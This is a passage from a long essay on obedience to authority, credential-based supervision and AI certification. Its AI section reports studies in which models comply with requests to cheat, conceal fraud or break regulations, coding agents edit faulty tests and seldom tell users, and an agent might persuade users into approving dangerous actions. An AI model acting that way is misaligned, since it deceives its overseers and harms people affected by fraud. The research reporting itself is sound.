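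The results of more recent experiments fall between those of the two telephone studies. Delaloye and colleagues (2020), also summarised by Simply Psychology, had an actor playing a senior physician give a wrong drug order to 48 teams in simulated emergencies with a child patient. Half the teams followed the order, and they were more likely to do so when the actor was domineering. Violato and colleagues (2022) had 59 respiratory therapy and paramedicine students watch a supposed senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube, and 38 of them challenged him directly. Simulation may make a bad order easier to follow, because participants know that no real patient can die. But it may also make the order easier to refuse, because they know that someone is assessing them and that no real senior will resent them afterwards.

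### Milgram and the people who predicted his results

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962 are the usual source for the claim that people underestimate obedience. In the basic version, as described in Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*, an experimenter told each participant to give another person, the "learner", increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, and the learner was an actor pretending to be in pain. In the standard versions, about 65% of participants continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

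Milgram also described the procedure to people who had not taken part. According to *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999), a group of Yale seniors predicted that 1.2% would obey to the end, and a group of psychiatrists predicted 0.125%. Milgram wrote to a colleague that the psychiatrists had been very certain and were wrong by a factor of 500.

Later researchers found smaller errors. Don Mixon asked people how 100 American men would behave in the experiment. On average, women estimated that 34% would obey fully and men estimated 44%. Both figures are too low, but 44% is not wildly wrong. Two other studies measured the share of people who predicted full obedience, which was 27% among Kaufmann and Kooman's participants and 24% among a group of Canadian officer candidates. Mixon also moved that share from 0% to 90% by changing how clearly the description of the experiment implied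 that the learner was in danger.

Mixon drew a more forgiving conclusion about the participants than Milgram did. The experimenter had told them that the shocks were painful but not dangerous, and they were in a university laboratory, where people don't expect scientists to let anyone die. Mixon thought they trusted the experimenter, whereas people predicting the results had imagined a more dangerous experiment. Blass quotes a reply by the psychologist V. Lee Hamilton, who grants that participants may have suspended their doubts but points out that they still pressed the switches. She compares them to employees who make an unsafe product because they can't believe the company would really endanger its customers.

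The archives give Mixon some support. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, of whether participants believed the learner was in pain. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed it gave lower shocks on average than those who didn't. Some of the apparent obedience therefore came from people who suspected a trick, although participants who gave high shocks may also have claimed afterwards that they had doubted the shocks were real. Griggs and Whitehead's *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments* reviews this and other criticisms, and describes how textbooks had come to leave out most of the older ones.

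Scholars also disagree about what kind of authority the experimenter had. Milgram first held that the experimenter was *in* authority, someone with the right to give orders in that room. His critics replied that the experimenter was *an* authority, whom participants believed because he seemed to know about shock machines. Blass showed students a film of an obedient participant and had them rank six explanations for his behaviour. They ranked expertise first and legitimacy a very close second, with no significant difference between the two. Milgram eventually accepted that the experimenter had both kinds of authority. One of Milgram's participants stopped at 255 volts, and the experimenter urged him to continue, saying that the shocks caused no permanent damage. The man replied that he was an electrical engineer and knew what shocks do. Like the nurses who knew Valium, he had his own knowledge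 to weigh against the title of the person giving the orders.

To find out how much Yale's name had contributed to obedience, Milgram repeated the experiment in a shabby office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, under the name of an invented research company. According to his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974), 19 of 40 participants obeyed fully, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if Yale's name did increase obedience, nearly half of the Bridgeport participants obeyed a man whose institution they had never heard of. Removing the experimenter's role had a larger effect. When the experimenter left the room and an apparent fellow participant proposed raising the shocks, only four of 20 participants went to the end.

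Knowing about these results doesn't seem to make people much more likely to refuse. In an unpublished 1982 study described by Blass, Shelton had people read a detailed summary of Milgram's experiment and then act as the experimenter in a similar one. The "teacher" they supervised was secretly an actor, who cursed, came close to tears and begged to stop. Of the 24 participants, 22 kept ordering the teacher to continue up to 450 volts.

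### When an AI system receives the instruction

People now give AI systems some instructions that an employee might have refused. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared how people and AI responded to the same instructions. They asked 390 people to write instructions for reporting ten die rolls, and higher reports earned the writers more money. Another 975 people carried out those instructions, as did the language model GPT-4. The human agents earned a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

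In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions almost every time. When the writer of the instructions wanted as much cheating as possible, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In a second task, where participants reported their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%.

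The tax results are less favorable to people than those figures suggest, because people were no more likely than GPT-4 to refuse outright. When the writer wanted to declare nothing, people and GPT-4 each declared the full income in 35% of cases. People compromised by declaring part of it in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-4, which mostly did exactly what the writer wanted.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 in December 2024 and January 2025, with similar results. They also tried adding warnings, including a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, which is about as specific as many professional codes. Even with that reminder, cheating was still the most common response to the die-roll requests in every model except GPT-4. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls worked best when placed at the end of the user's own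 instruction, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to put it there.

These models are old by the standards of the field, and newer results vary widely. *I must delete the evidence*, a paper from April 2026, had a chief executive instruct AI agents to help conceal fraud and violent crime, ten times per model. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused every time, Grok 4 refused half the time, and GLM 4.7 never refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused every time, although it had complied with 98% of the requests to cheat at dice in Köbis and colleagues' experiment. Whether a model refuses to help with serious crimes is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will refuse to help with petty ones.

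In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) varied the rank of the person giving the order, which neither earlier experiment did. They tested twelve newer models, most of which anyone can download. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant and was told to keep costs down. Its prompt also mentioned an environmental regulation, and suppliers with environmental certification charged nearly twice as much as the others. When a manager had authorised the assistant to choose any supplier, the rate at which models chose certified suppliers fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. A board policy that put cost first lowered that rate even more reliably. Some models resisted more when an employee merely claimed the authority to make an exception.

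Some of what looks like obedience to a manager in these tests may be a reasonable reading of a vague rule. The prompt said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering purchases over $1,000, without saying what it required. When the prompt stated the requirement as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied with the regulation every time in the basic test, which had no manager or board.

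Two other findings by Okamoto and colleagues resemble what happened on the hospital wards. The most effective pressure they tried was an urgent deadline, and Dr Smith was also in a desperate hurry. With a vague rule, a small fine and no instruction to put the law first, the deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or below. A neutral question such as "can you double-check that?" often led a model that had broken the rule to correct itself, much as consultation may have helped Rank and Jacobson's nurses.

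AI systems can also fail to decline work they cannot do properly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 600 runs in which coding agents faced tasks they could complete only by cheating, for instance by editing the faulty test their program had to pass. The right response was to say that the task was impossible as set. Three of the models cheated in a total of 264 runs, and the agent clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of those. Pressure raised the odds of cheating by about three quarters, though the data are also compatible with almost no increase.

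The same researchers had earlier asked the models whether they would take shortcuts in a series of dilemmas. Their answers correlated only weakly with how often they later cheated (a rank correlation of 0.30, which could be chance). Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the dilemmas differed from the coding tasks. Still, asking an AI system what it would refuse may be no more reliable than asking Hofling's 33 nurses what they would refuse.

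### Relying on someone else to refuse

A doctor's title makes a nurse less likely to refuse his order, while her role leads others to expect that she would refuse a dangerous one. Suppose doctors give nurses 100 wrong orders. Someone who believed the questionnaire answers would expect the nurses to carry out about six. They would carry out 11 at the rate Rank and Jacobson found, 50 at the rate of Delaloye and colleagues' teams, and 95 at the rate Hofling found.

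There is better evidence that people overestimate how often others will refuse than that a person's role causes the overestimate. Milgram's participants had no professional duty to refuse, and people still expected them to. In a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues, described by Simply Psychology, 414 adults predicted far less obedience than Milgram had found, and even less for themselves than for others. Telling half of them Milgram's 65% obedience figure did not significantly change their predictions for themselves. None of these researchers asked patients how often they would expect a nurse to refuse a doctor's bad order, compared with an untrained assistant in the same position. That comparison would show whether the nurse's role raises patients' estimates or whether they are simply too optimistic about everyone.

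A patient who knows that a nurse handles every prescription may think two professionals have judged the dose to be safe. But if the nurse gave it just because a doctor ordered it, only the doctor has judged it. The doctor may also be less careful if he assumes a nurse would catch a mistake.

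## How do credentials decide how much supervision someone gets?

A nurse who questions a doctor's order is checking the doctor's work. A hospital doesn't have time to check every decision, so it has to choose whose work to check and how closely, often based on credentials.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

d × e × L > C

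Here d is the share of errors the check catches, e is the chance of an error, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and C is the cost of the check. A credential affects this calculation mainly by lowering e.

Suppose the patient can check an answer about her medicines by ringing her doctor. The call costs her one unit of trouble and would catch 80% of wrong answers. With the chances of error from the worked example, the call is worth this much to her:

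| Who answered | Chance of error | Value of a check if an error costs 5 | Value of a check if an error costs 20 | Loss above which a check pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | 0.295 | 1.18 | 4.72 | 4.2 |
| Credential, t = 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.90 | 3.60 | 5.6 |
| Credential, sound issuer | 0.122 | 0.49 | 1.95 | 10.2 |

If a wrong answer would mean a loss of 5 units, she should ring after asking the unlicensed man but not after asking a pharmacist, even if she only half trusts the issuer of the pharmacist's licence. If the loss would be 20, she should ring whoever answered. The licence changes her decision only when the loss is between about 4 and 10 units. Smaller losses are too small to justify checking anyone, and larger ones justify checking everyone. A hospital may therefore fully trust a nurse's licence and still have a second nurse check every dose of a dangerous drug.

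A habit of declining doubtful cases can reduce the need for checks more than a licence does. The unlicensed man who declines three quarters of the questions he would have got wrong still gets 9.5% of his remaining answers wrong, so checking them is worthwhile only if the loss from a mistake is above about 13. He needs less checking than a pharmacist who answers everything, but an employer who looked only at licences would supervise him instead of the pharmacist.

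A licence is also an imprecise guide to how much supervision someone needs, because it covers many tasks at once. A pharmacist may rarely be wrong about painkillers but often be wrong about drugs for rare cancers, where a mistake also does more harm. Medical educators have tried to solve this by certifying trainees for one task at a time.

### Permission for a single task

Olle ten Cate, a Dutch professor of medical education, proposed the *entrustable professional activity*, or EPA, in 2005. In *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, ten Cate and Taylor (2020) define it as a unit of professional practice that a supervisor can hand over completely to a trainee who has shown she can do it unsupervised. An EPA is a piece of work, such as "managing patients with cataract", so a personal quality like good communication doesn't qualify.

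A medical licence should guarantee that its holder is ready to practise unsupervised, but unsupervised practice covers more than any teacher can observe. An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is small enough to observe, but it must also contribute to care, which for ten Cate and Taylor means that nobody needs to check the result again. A student nurse who takes and records a temperature without a second check has carried out a very small EPA. Ranking possible diagnoses is a useful exercise for a medical student, but it isn't an EPA if a supervisor has to review the ranking.

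The assessors decide how much supervision the trainee needs for that task, on a scale of five levels, rather than giving her a mark. At level 1 she may only watch. At level 2 she does the work with a supervisor in the room, and at level 3 the supervisor is elsewhere but can come quickly. At level 4 she works unsupervised, and at level 5 she may supervise others. The same trainee can be at level 4 for one task and level 2 for another. Unlike a mark, which describes work she has already done, the level is a prediction about how she will do with patients she has not yet seen.

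A full description of an EPA also lists what could go wrong. For cataract patients, the list includes a torn lens capsule during surgery, infection inside the eye afterwards, and needless expense. Ten Cate and Taylor wanted this list because assessors too often consider only how their decision will affect the trainee, and so promote a struggling trainee when they lack firm grounds to fail her. The list makes them consider how bad an error would be as well as how likely it is.

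Assessors judge other qualities besides ability. In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), ten Cate also names integrity, reliability and humility, meaning that a trainee recognises her limits and asks for help when she reaches them. The later guide adds agency, a readiness to act when something needs doing even if it isn't strictly her job. Humility has the most direct bearing on supervision. A trainee who will call for help in a difficult case can safely work alone sooner than an equally skilled one who won't, because the supervisor doesn't have to be present to learn that the case is difficult. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking trainees what they will do when they don't know what to do. Their answers only state what they intend, though, and Hofling's study of nurses showed that such statements may be a poor guide to what people actually do.

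Supervisors on every ward make decisions of this kind daily. One might send a trainee to admit a patient and agree to review the case in the morning if the patient is stable. That decision covers one occasion, and the supervisor makes it knowing the patient, the trainee and how busy the ward is. A lasting certificate allows the trainee to see all such patients on her own, and according to ten Cate it gives her a duty to do so as well as a right. People who have never met her will rely on it for patients whom nobody has yet examined, so granting it requires much more evidence than one case handled well. Ten Cate and Taylor want a committee to grant it after considering observations, discussions, test results and the views of several colleagues.

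Experience is part of the evidence for how much supervision a trainee needs, but a count of procedures is a poor substitute for the rest of that evidence. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study of trainees learning colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Trainees were customarily required to do 140 supervised procedures before working independently, but it took 500 for every trainee in the study to reach a 90% success rate. Some must have reached it much earlier, so any fixed number would let some trainees work alone too soon and hold others back.

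A certificate for an EPA can also lapse. The EPA's description should state how long the holder can go without practising the task before permission expires. This period varies because some skills need weekly or monthly use, while others last a few years without it. Someone who returns to the task after the period has passed should work under supervision until she has re-established trust. However, the training institution that sets the period cannot enforce it once a doctor has left.

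A certificate may also be less useful in a new place. Ten Cate and Taylor think comparable hospitals should recognise one another's certificates, but they give the example of a resident who moves from a general hospital to a specialist centre that takes only highly complex cases. Although she managed complicated births unsupervised at the general hospital, she may need supervision again for a time. She is as skilled as before, but she is more likely to make mistakes because her patients are harder to treat.

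### How far supervisors agree

A level of supervision is useful only if it depends more on the trainee than on which supervisor gave the rating. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, examined 45,526 ratings that 448 supervisors gave to 466 Taiwanese doctors training in ear, nose and throat surgery. Differences between trainees accounted for 26.9% of the variation in ratings. Differences in supervisors' strictness accounted for 10.8%, and another 10.4% arose because particular supervisors rated particular trainees higher or lower than their colleagues did. The largest share, 40.1%, was specific to the occasion or unexplained, which includes the effects of the patient, the trainee's good and bad days, and error.

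A single rating is therefore weak evidence, but an average of many is much better. Chen and colleagues measured the reliability of these averages with a coefficient that would be 1 if the averages differed only because the trainees did. They projected that it would reach 0.65 with ten well-spread ratings, 0.76 with 20 ratings from five supervisors, and 0.80 with 30 from six. Researchers often treat 0.80 as good enough, but this is a convention and doesn't prove that a decision is safe.

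The typical trainee had 87 ratings across 11 EPAs, or about eight for each. The coefficient describes readiness across the whole specialty, so it doesn't establish that eight ratings are enough to certify someone for one task. The model also didn't adjust for year of training. Supervisors expect a final-year trainee to need far less supervision than a beginner, so part of the 26.9% probably reflects seniority, and distinguishing between two trainees in the same year would be harder.

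The number of ratings American medical students need varies widely between institutions. Lister, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship*, studied 398 students at the University of Minnesota and found that five ratings from five assessors reached a reliability of 0.80. That figure is based on 72 students doing one task, taking a history and examining the patient. They also cite a study of several institutions in which the number needed ranged from three to more than 560. Minnesota may need so few because it trains some of its staff in these assessments.

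Even five ratings for each of the 13 core tasks would add up to 65, but the students averaged 25 during the eight-week placement. Supervisors rarely rated some of the tasks where an unsupervised mistake could be most serious. Students averaged only 0.40 ratings for recognising a patient who needs urgent care and 0.37 for obtaining informed consent. Minnesota deals with this by having committees combine ratings from all the required placements. In an earlier national pilot, none of the participating schools felt ready to use such decisions for promotion or graduation.

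The same trainee can be judged to need different amounts of supervision. Humphrey-Murto, D'Aoust and colleagues (2025), in *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters*, showed 57 Canadian supervisors five videos of the same resident, each with a different patient. He had trained to give an average performance in all five. On a scale from 1 (the supervisor would have to do the task) to 5 (the supervisor would not need to be there), his mean rating ranged from 2.84 with a patient who had a severe urinary infection to 3.91 with one in heart failure. Supervisors watching the same video also disagreed, with a standard deviation of 0.70 to 0.85. A different patient or supervisor could therefore change his rating by about one level, for example from needing occasional prompts to needing a supervisor on hand just in case.

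Humphrey-Murto and colleagues were mainly interested in reputation. Before the first video, a third of the supervisors read a report describing the resident as strong, a third read one describing him as weak, and the rest read no report. Overall, the reports did not significantly change the ratings. In the fourth video, supervisors who had read the negative report rated him higher than those who had read none, the opposite of what a simple bias would produce, though this may be chance. The question is still open, because earlier experiments had found that even a description such as "below-average" lowered ratings, and this experiment, with 19 supervisors in each group, could easily have missed a modest bias.

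Trainees seem to rate themselves cautiously. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, trainees and supervisors used a nine-point scale to rate how independently the trainee could work. Their ratings matched 32% of the time and were within one point of each other 66% of the time. On average, trainees gave themselves 6.1, while supervisors gave them 6.8. This caution is reassuring for patients, but trainees who underrate themselves also use supervision that others may need more.

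Supervisors can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Gray and colleagues' study of hospital doctors, supervisors' ratings from residency predicted none of the patient outcomes. Those ratings used a different scale, though, and supervisors may find it easier to judge how much help a trainee needs than how much medicine she knows. To find out whether they judge this accurately, researchers would have to compare levels of supervision with what later happened to patients.

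### Entrustment for AI tools

The same approach can apply to AI systems, since a hospital or medical school must also decide which tasks to give them and how closely to oversee them. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan, ten Cate and colleagues (2025) propose this for tools that help educate health professionals, such as those that screen medical school applications or appraise teachers' feedback.

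For a particular task, educators would judge an AI tool on its ability (whether it performs the task accurately), integrity (whether it is transparent and honest) and benevolence (whether it conforms to ethical principles). They would weigh these together with the risks of using the tool, then place it on an entrustment scale designed for AI, which would determine its role in the task. Gin and colleagues, as quoted in *AI, Automation Bias, and Social Accountability in Medical Education*, also consider the context of use, the user's accountability, and the relationship between the AI, its developers and its users, so two schools could reasonably place the same product at different levels.

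Humility affects how much checking a tool needs, as it does for a trainee. It is not one of the three characteristics, although openness about uncertainty might count as part of integrity.

*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) builds on this proposal but ranks uses of AI by how much damage an unreviewed error would do. Formatting and summarising are at level 1, study aids at level 2, and simulated patients at level 3. At level 4, AI helps teachers design cases and examinations. At level 5, it informs serious judgments about students, for example by summarising evidence for the committee that decides whether they progress. Admissions, grading and progression decisions that no human reviews are at level 0, where AI should not be used.

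Higher levels on this scale require more oversight. A level 5 use needs local testing, a record of what the system did, an accountable person and a way for students to appeal, whereas a level 5 trainee is ready to supervise others. *SCALES-AI*, a similar proposal for emergency medicine education that adds equity to the characteristics assessors judge, reserves its top level for full autonomy on low-stakes tasks. Someone who learns only that a tool is "level 5" could therefore badly misjudge how much checking it needs.

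Patil and colleagues also explain how AI systems differ from trainees. Unlike a trainee, an AI system does not learn from a supervisor's correction and is not morally accountable for what it does, and it may get worse without warning when its developer updates the model. Months of good work by a trainee are a reason to expect at least as good work next month, but the same record for an AI system is much weaker evidence if next month's version is a different model. Patil and colleagues want schools to record which version they tested and to keep testing it.

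Both scales are proposals, and it is unknown whether people would apply them consistently. *SCALES-AI* includes a form on which assessors record independent ratings before agreeing on one, so a school could at least check whether its staff disagree about tools as much as supervisors disagree about trainees. Outside education, Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals also relaxes human review in phases.

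### Autonomy certificates for AI agents

An AI agent takes actions, such as running code or browsing the web, so its user has to decide when to step in as well as whether to check the result. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

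The five levels are named after the user's role. An operator (level 1) does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (level 2) shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant (level 3) gives the agent advice and preferences when asked. An approver (level 4) deals only with obstacles and signs off important actions. An observer (level 5) can read the logs and switch the agent off but can't otherwise intervene.

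An *autonomy certificate* would state the highest level of autonomy at which an AI agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit the agent to an outside issuer, such as a government body, nonprofit or company, with a written argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The issuer would test the agent privately before granting the certificate. Other developers and agents could then use the certificate to decide how to work with the agent.

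A level 4 autonomy certificate for an agent means that it will still stop for approval, but it may do the task badly. In the checking rule, the certificate is evidence that the user will get an opportunity to check. A trainee's level 4 certificate is instead evidence about the chance of error, because it means that she does the task well enough to work unsupervised. A user who mistook an autonomy certificate for a mark of quality would check too little.

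A trainee's permission lapses when she stops practising, while an agent's certificate would become invalid when someone changed the agent's specifications or surroundings. This is because changes such as adding a tool for editing a database create new situations in which the agent ought to ask first. The developer would then have to apply again, though the issuer could deal with minor changes quickly.

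Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's autonomy by having it attempt tasks alone, then adding more and more help from a user until it succeeds often enough. The least help that suffices would determine its level. But an agent that needs help may not ask for it. Suppose an agent completes its tasks only when a user corrects its plan, yet goes ahead with a bad plan if nobody intervenes. The test could place it at a low level of autonomy because it needs so much help, although in use it would act alone and fail. An issuer would need to record what the agent does when help is available and it hasn't asked, and the same question of humility arises with trainees.

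### When certification removes the checks on itself

The main objection to letting credentials decide supervision is that people may stop making the checks that would reveal a bad credential. At a loss of 5 units, patients who follow the checking rule call their doctors to check the unlicensed man's answers but not the pharmacist's. Out of 1,000 answers each, he gets 295 wrong and she gets 122 wrong. The calls catch 236 of his errors and none of hers, so anyone who compared the records of caught errors would conclude that pharmacists are almost perfect.

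If the licensing body started passing candidates at random, new pharmacists would give 295 wrong answers in 1,000, just as he does, and the record of caught mistakes would still be empty. Patients would trust the licensing body as much as before until some of the errors did visible harm, and many errors never do. The objection is especially strong for EPAs, because ten Cate and Taylor define them as work that needs no second check.

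Credentials can weaken checks even when people still make them. Participants in Wischnewski and colleagues' experiment were slightly less vigilant before using a system if they had heard it was certified. If trust in a licence halves the share of errors that a check catches, from 80% to 40%, checking the pharmacist at a loss of 20 is worth only 0.98, less than its cost. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve whatever an agent proposes without reading it. They say an agent that needs only a simple approval to make money may be about as risky as one that needs none. They add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve dangerous actions.

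The usual response is to keep checking a sample of certified work and to make holders renew their credentials. Suppose someone checks one in ten of the pharmacist's answers at random. Over 1,000 answers, those 100 checks would find about ten mistakes if the licence is sound and about 24 if it has become worthless, a difference that chance would seldom produce. Over 100 answers, they would find about one mistake or two, a difference too small to show much. An employer who pools the results for many pharmacists would notice the problem far sooner than one patient could.

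Sampling costs more than it saves as long as the licence is sound, because otherwise the rule would already have recommended checking everything. At a loss of 5, the 100 checks cost 51 units more than the harm they prevent. At a loss of 10, they cost about two units more. If the licence became worthless and nobody noticed, that would cost about 1,360 units over the next 1,000 answers at the same loss of 10. Sampling is therefore easiest to justify when the credential was only just enough to make full checking unnecessary.

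Some proposals already include continued oversight. Ten Cate keeps trainees under clinical oversight even after they receive a lasting certificate, but only until they qualify. *SCALES-AI* bases the frequency of audits on the tool's level and requires a new assessment when the model, its prompts or the relevant guidelines change, or when the tool's performance drifts.

However, the sample has to be random. Minnesota's students needed three ratings a week and opened the rating form themselves after a supervisor had watched them. Some may have asked for a rating mainly when things had gone well. A developer who chose which of an agent's logs to send to an auditor could also favor the ones that went well.

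Requiring credentials to be renewed catches a holder whose skill has faded or an agent that has changed, but it can't reveal that the issuer was testing the wrong thing, because the holder would pass the same test again. Renewal also depends on someone knowing that a change has happened. A school won't know to ask for a new assessment of an AI tool if the developer has updated the model without telling anyone.

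Sampling, for its part, finds little when errors are rare, so renewal has to test for those directly, as a pilot's simulator exam does.

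## What happens when people distrust the institution that issued the credential?

Suppose a patient hears that people distrust the body that licensed her pharmacist. How she should treat the pharmacist's advice depends on the reason for the distrust. People may doubt the body's *ability*, because they think it can't tell good candidates from bad ones. They may doubt its *honesty*, because they think it knowingly licenses bad candidates who pay. Or they may not share its *values*. A licensing body could examine candidates well and honestly but still favour pharmacists who recommend whatever costs the health service least, when the patient would rather pay more to avoid side effects.

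These doubts need different remedies. In the worked example, doubt about the issuer's ability lowers the patient's estimate of the probability that a licence holder is competent from 0.79 towards 0.30, and a better examination would fix this. If the examination is sound but the issuer also sells licences to a quarter of the candidates who fail it, then out of 1,000 candidates, about 278 competent and 228 incompetent people get a licence. The estimate is then 0.55. Even a perfect examination would raise it only to 0.63, because the issuer would still sell licences to a quarter of those who failed.

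A better credentialing exam or a more honest examiner does little for a patient who rejects the values of the institution that issued her pharmacist's credential. She can believe everything the pharmacist says about how two medicines interact and still ignore the pharmacist's advice about which one to take.

### Trust in a seal and trust in its issuer

The most direct test of whether trust in the issuer matters is *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study of seals that vouch for AI systems. It found that seals generally made no difference to how much participants trusted an AI system, but participants who trusted the institution behind the seal trusted the system more.

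This second result is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. Researchers can decide who sees a seal, but participants already trust the issuer to different degrees. Someone who trusts institutions may also trust AI systems, with or without a seal, and someone who likes a system may think better of whoever vouches for it. To show that trust in the issuer makes a seal work, researchers would have to change that trust. They could tell a random half of participants that the issuer had once certified a system without testing it, then check whether the seal had less effect on that half.

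The lack of a general effect is also puzzling. If the seal had reassured people who trusted the issuer and had no effect on everyone else, average trust should have risen. Either the rise was too small to detect or the seal put some people off. A company that displays a worthless credential may look as if it has something to hide, even though the credential itself should not put anyone off. Labels did raise trust in de Almeida and colleagues' experiments, but participants read that a panel of experts had checked the system, so they had less reason to doubt the issuer.

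Wischnewski and colleagues also found that participants most wanted seals to provide verification, even though they understood seals for verification the least. People who want a check they don't understand have to rely heavily on whoever carries it out.

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 British adults how much they approved of different AI certifiers. Each participant judged one certifier across eight uses of AI, from reading medical scans to setting insurance prices. All of them read that the certifier would test against the same international standards. On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for a non-governmental organisation, 4.19 for a commercial auditor and 4.17 for a company that certified itself. The government's lead over the last two was statistically significant, even though Blösser and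 Weihrauch had chosen Britain partly because its people had the lowest trust in government in Europe.

Participants approved of outside commercial auditors no more than they approved of companies certifying themselves. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference. Participants may also have thought that an auditor who depends on a company's fees is hardly independent of it. But they didn't seem to suspect the government of a similar conflict of interest. The questions on public safety included software that decides where to send police, which the government would be certifying for its own use. Participants' approval of the government was still clearly higher on these questions than their approval of commercial auditors.

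These answers concern who ought to certify AI, and none of the participants saw a certified system. Blösser and Weihrauch also didn't offer universities as an option, so the government may have done well only because the alternatives were weak. They cite a 2021 survey by Gillespie and colleagues, in which 6,054 people in five countries said whom they trusted to develop and govern AI. Respondents trusted universities most, and governments and commercial bodies least.

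Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users to look more closely at people's reasons, in a study presented at CHI in 2026. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary of the study, both groups wanted an independent certifier, but lay users had a better opinion of certification than experts did. Perhaps the experts knew more about how little a test can establish, in which case their doubt would be about ability. Lay users wanted the checks repeated every year, while experts wanted them repeated after each update, which suits AI systems better. The study interviewed too few people to show how common any of these views are.

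### When the expert disagrees with you

Doubts about values are easiest to study through the person who holds the credential, because a researcher can vary the opinions attributed to an expert while keeping the qualifications the same. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) did this in the last of three studies of Americans, reported in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*.

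In the first study, 208 people described what they would look for in an expert, and the expert's politics did not rank high. In the second, 498 people read short biographies of fictional experts on six topics, including skincare, investments and police brutality. Trust rose by 0.54 standard deviations when the expert had studied the topic for a long time, by 0.53 when the degree was relevant, and by 0.41 when other scientists had recognised the work. A degree from an Ivy League university instead of a little-known college added only 0.11. Participants cared much more about the subject of the degree than about which college awarded it, which makes sense if they assumed any college teaches its subjects well enough.

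The third study had 1,776 participants, about half of them for abortion rights and half against. Each read a biography, laid out like a Wikipedia page, of a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. In one version, the researcher was well qualified, with a medical degree, a research career since graduation and two earlier books. In the other, the researcher had a degree in mechanical engineering, had worked for ten years at a consulting company and had studied abortion for only three years before the book came out. The page also described the researcher as for or against abortion rights or, in place of a position, mentioned only a home and a spouse. Participants then rated the researcher's expertise and credibility, and these ratings made up a seven-point trust score.

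When participants didn't know the researcher's views, the doctor scored 4.92 for trust and the engineer 3.98. An engineer who agreed with them scored 5.05, about the same as the doctor of unknown views, while a doctor who disagreed with them scored 4.01, no better than the engineer of unknown views. Agreement explained 19.5% of the variation in trust, and qualifications explained 7.5%. Going from disagreement to agreement raised the score by about two points, and having the better qualifications raised it by about one. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights showed the same bias.

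Qualifications still raised participants' trust, by about the same amount whether or not the researcher agreed with them. But participants also rated the qualifications of a researcher who agreed with them more highly. They thought this researcher had studied the topic for longer and had a more relevant degree, even though the biography stated both facts. In UC Irvine's *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose*, Güngör explains that people can do this because "they know what a good expert should look like". This difference in ratings was much smaller than the effect of agreement on trust, so it can explain only part of the bias.

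Some of the bias could be sound reasoning. If a patient is certain that two medicines are safe together and the pharmacist says they aren't, she must conclude that the pharmacist has made a mistake. In the worked example, one mistake lowers the estimate of competence almost as much as a licence raises it, so disagreement could lead people to credit a doctor with no more expertise than an engineer. Even if the patient were only 90% sure, disagreement would lower her estimate of the probability that a licensed pharmacist is competent from 0.79 to 0.56.

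The same reasoning can't explain why agreement raised the engineer to the doctor's level. In the example, one correct answer is far weaker evidence of competence than a sound licence. No matter how sure the patient is of her own answer, she should not rank an unlicensed man who agrees with her once as highly as a licensed pharmacist whose opinion she hasn't heard.

Another defence is that abortion is partly a moral question, which a medical degree does not settle. A reader therefore has some reason to prefer a writer who shares her values, but that doesn't make a degree in mechanical engineering any more relevant. A similar bias also appears in tasks that don't involve values. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found in *Epistemic spillovers* that participants thought people with similar politics were better at such tasks, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate.

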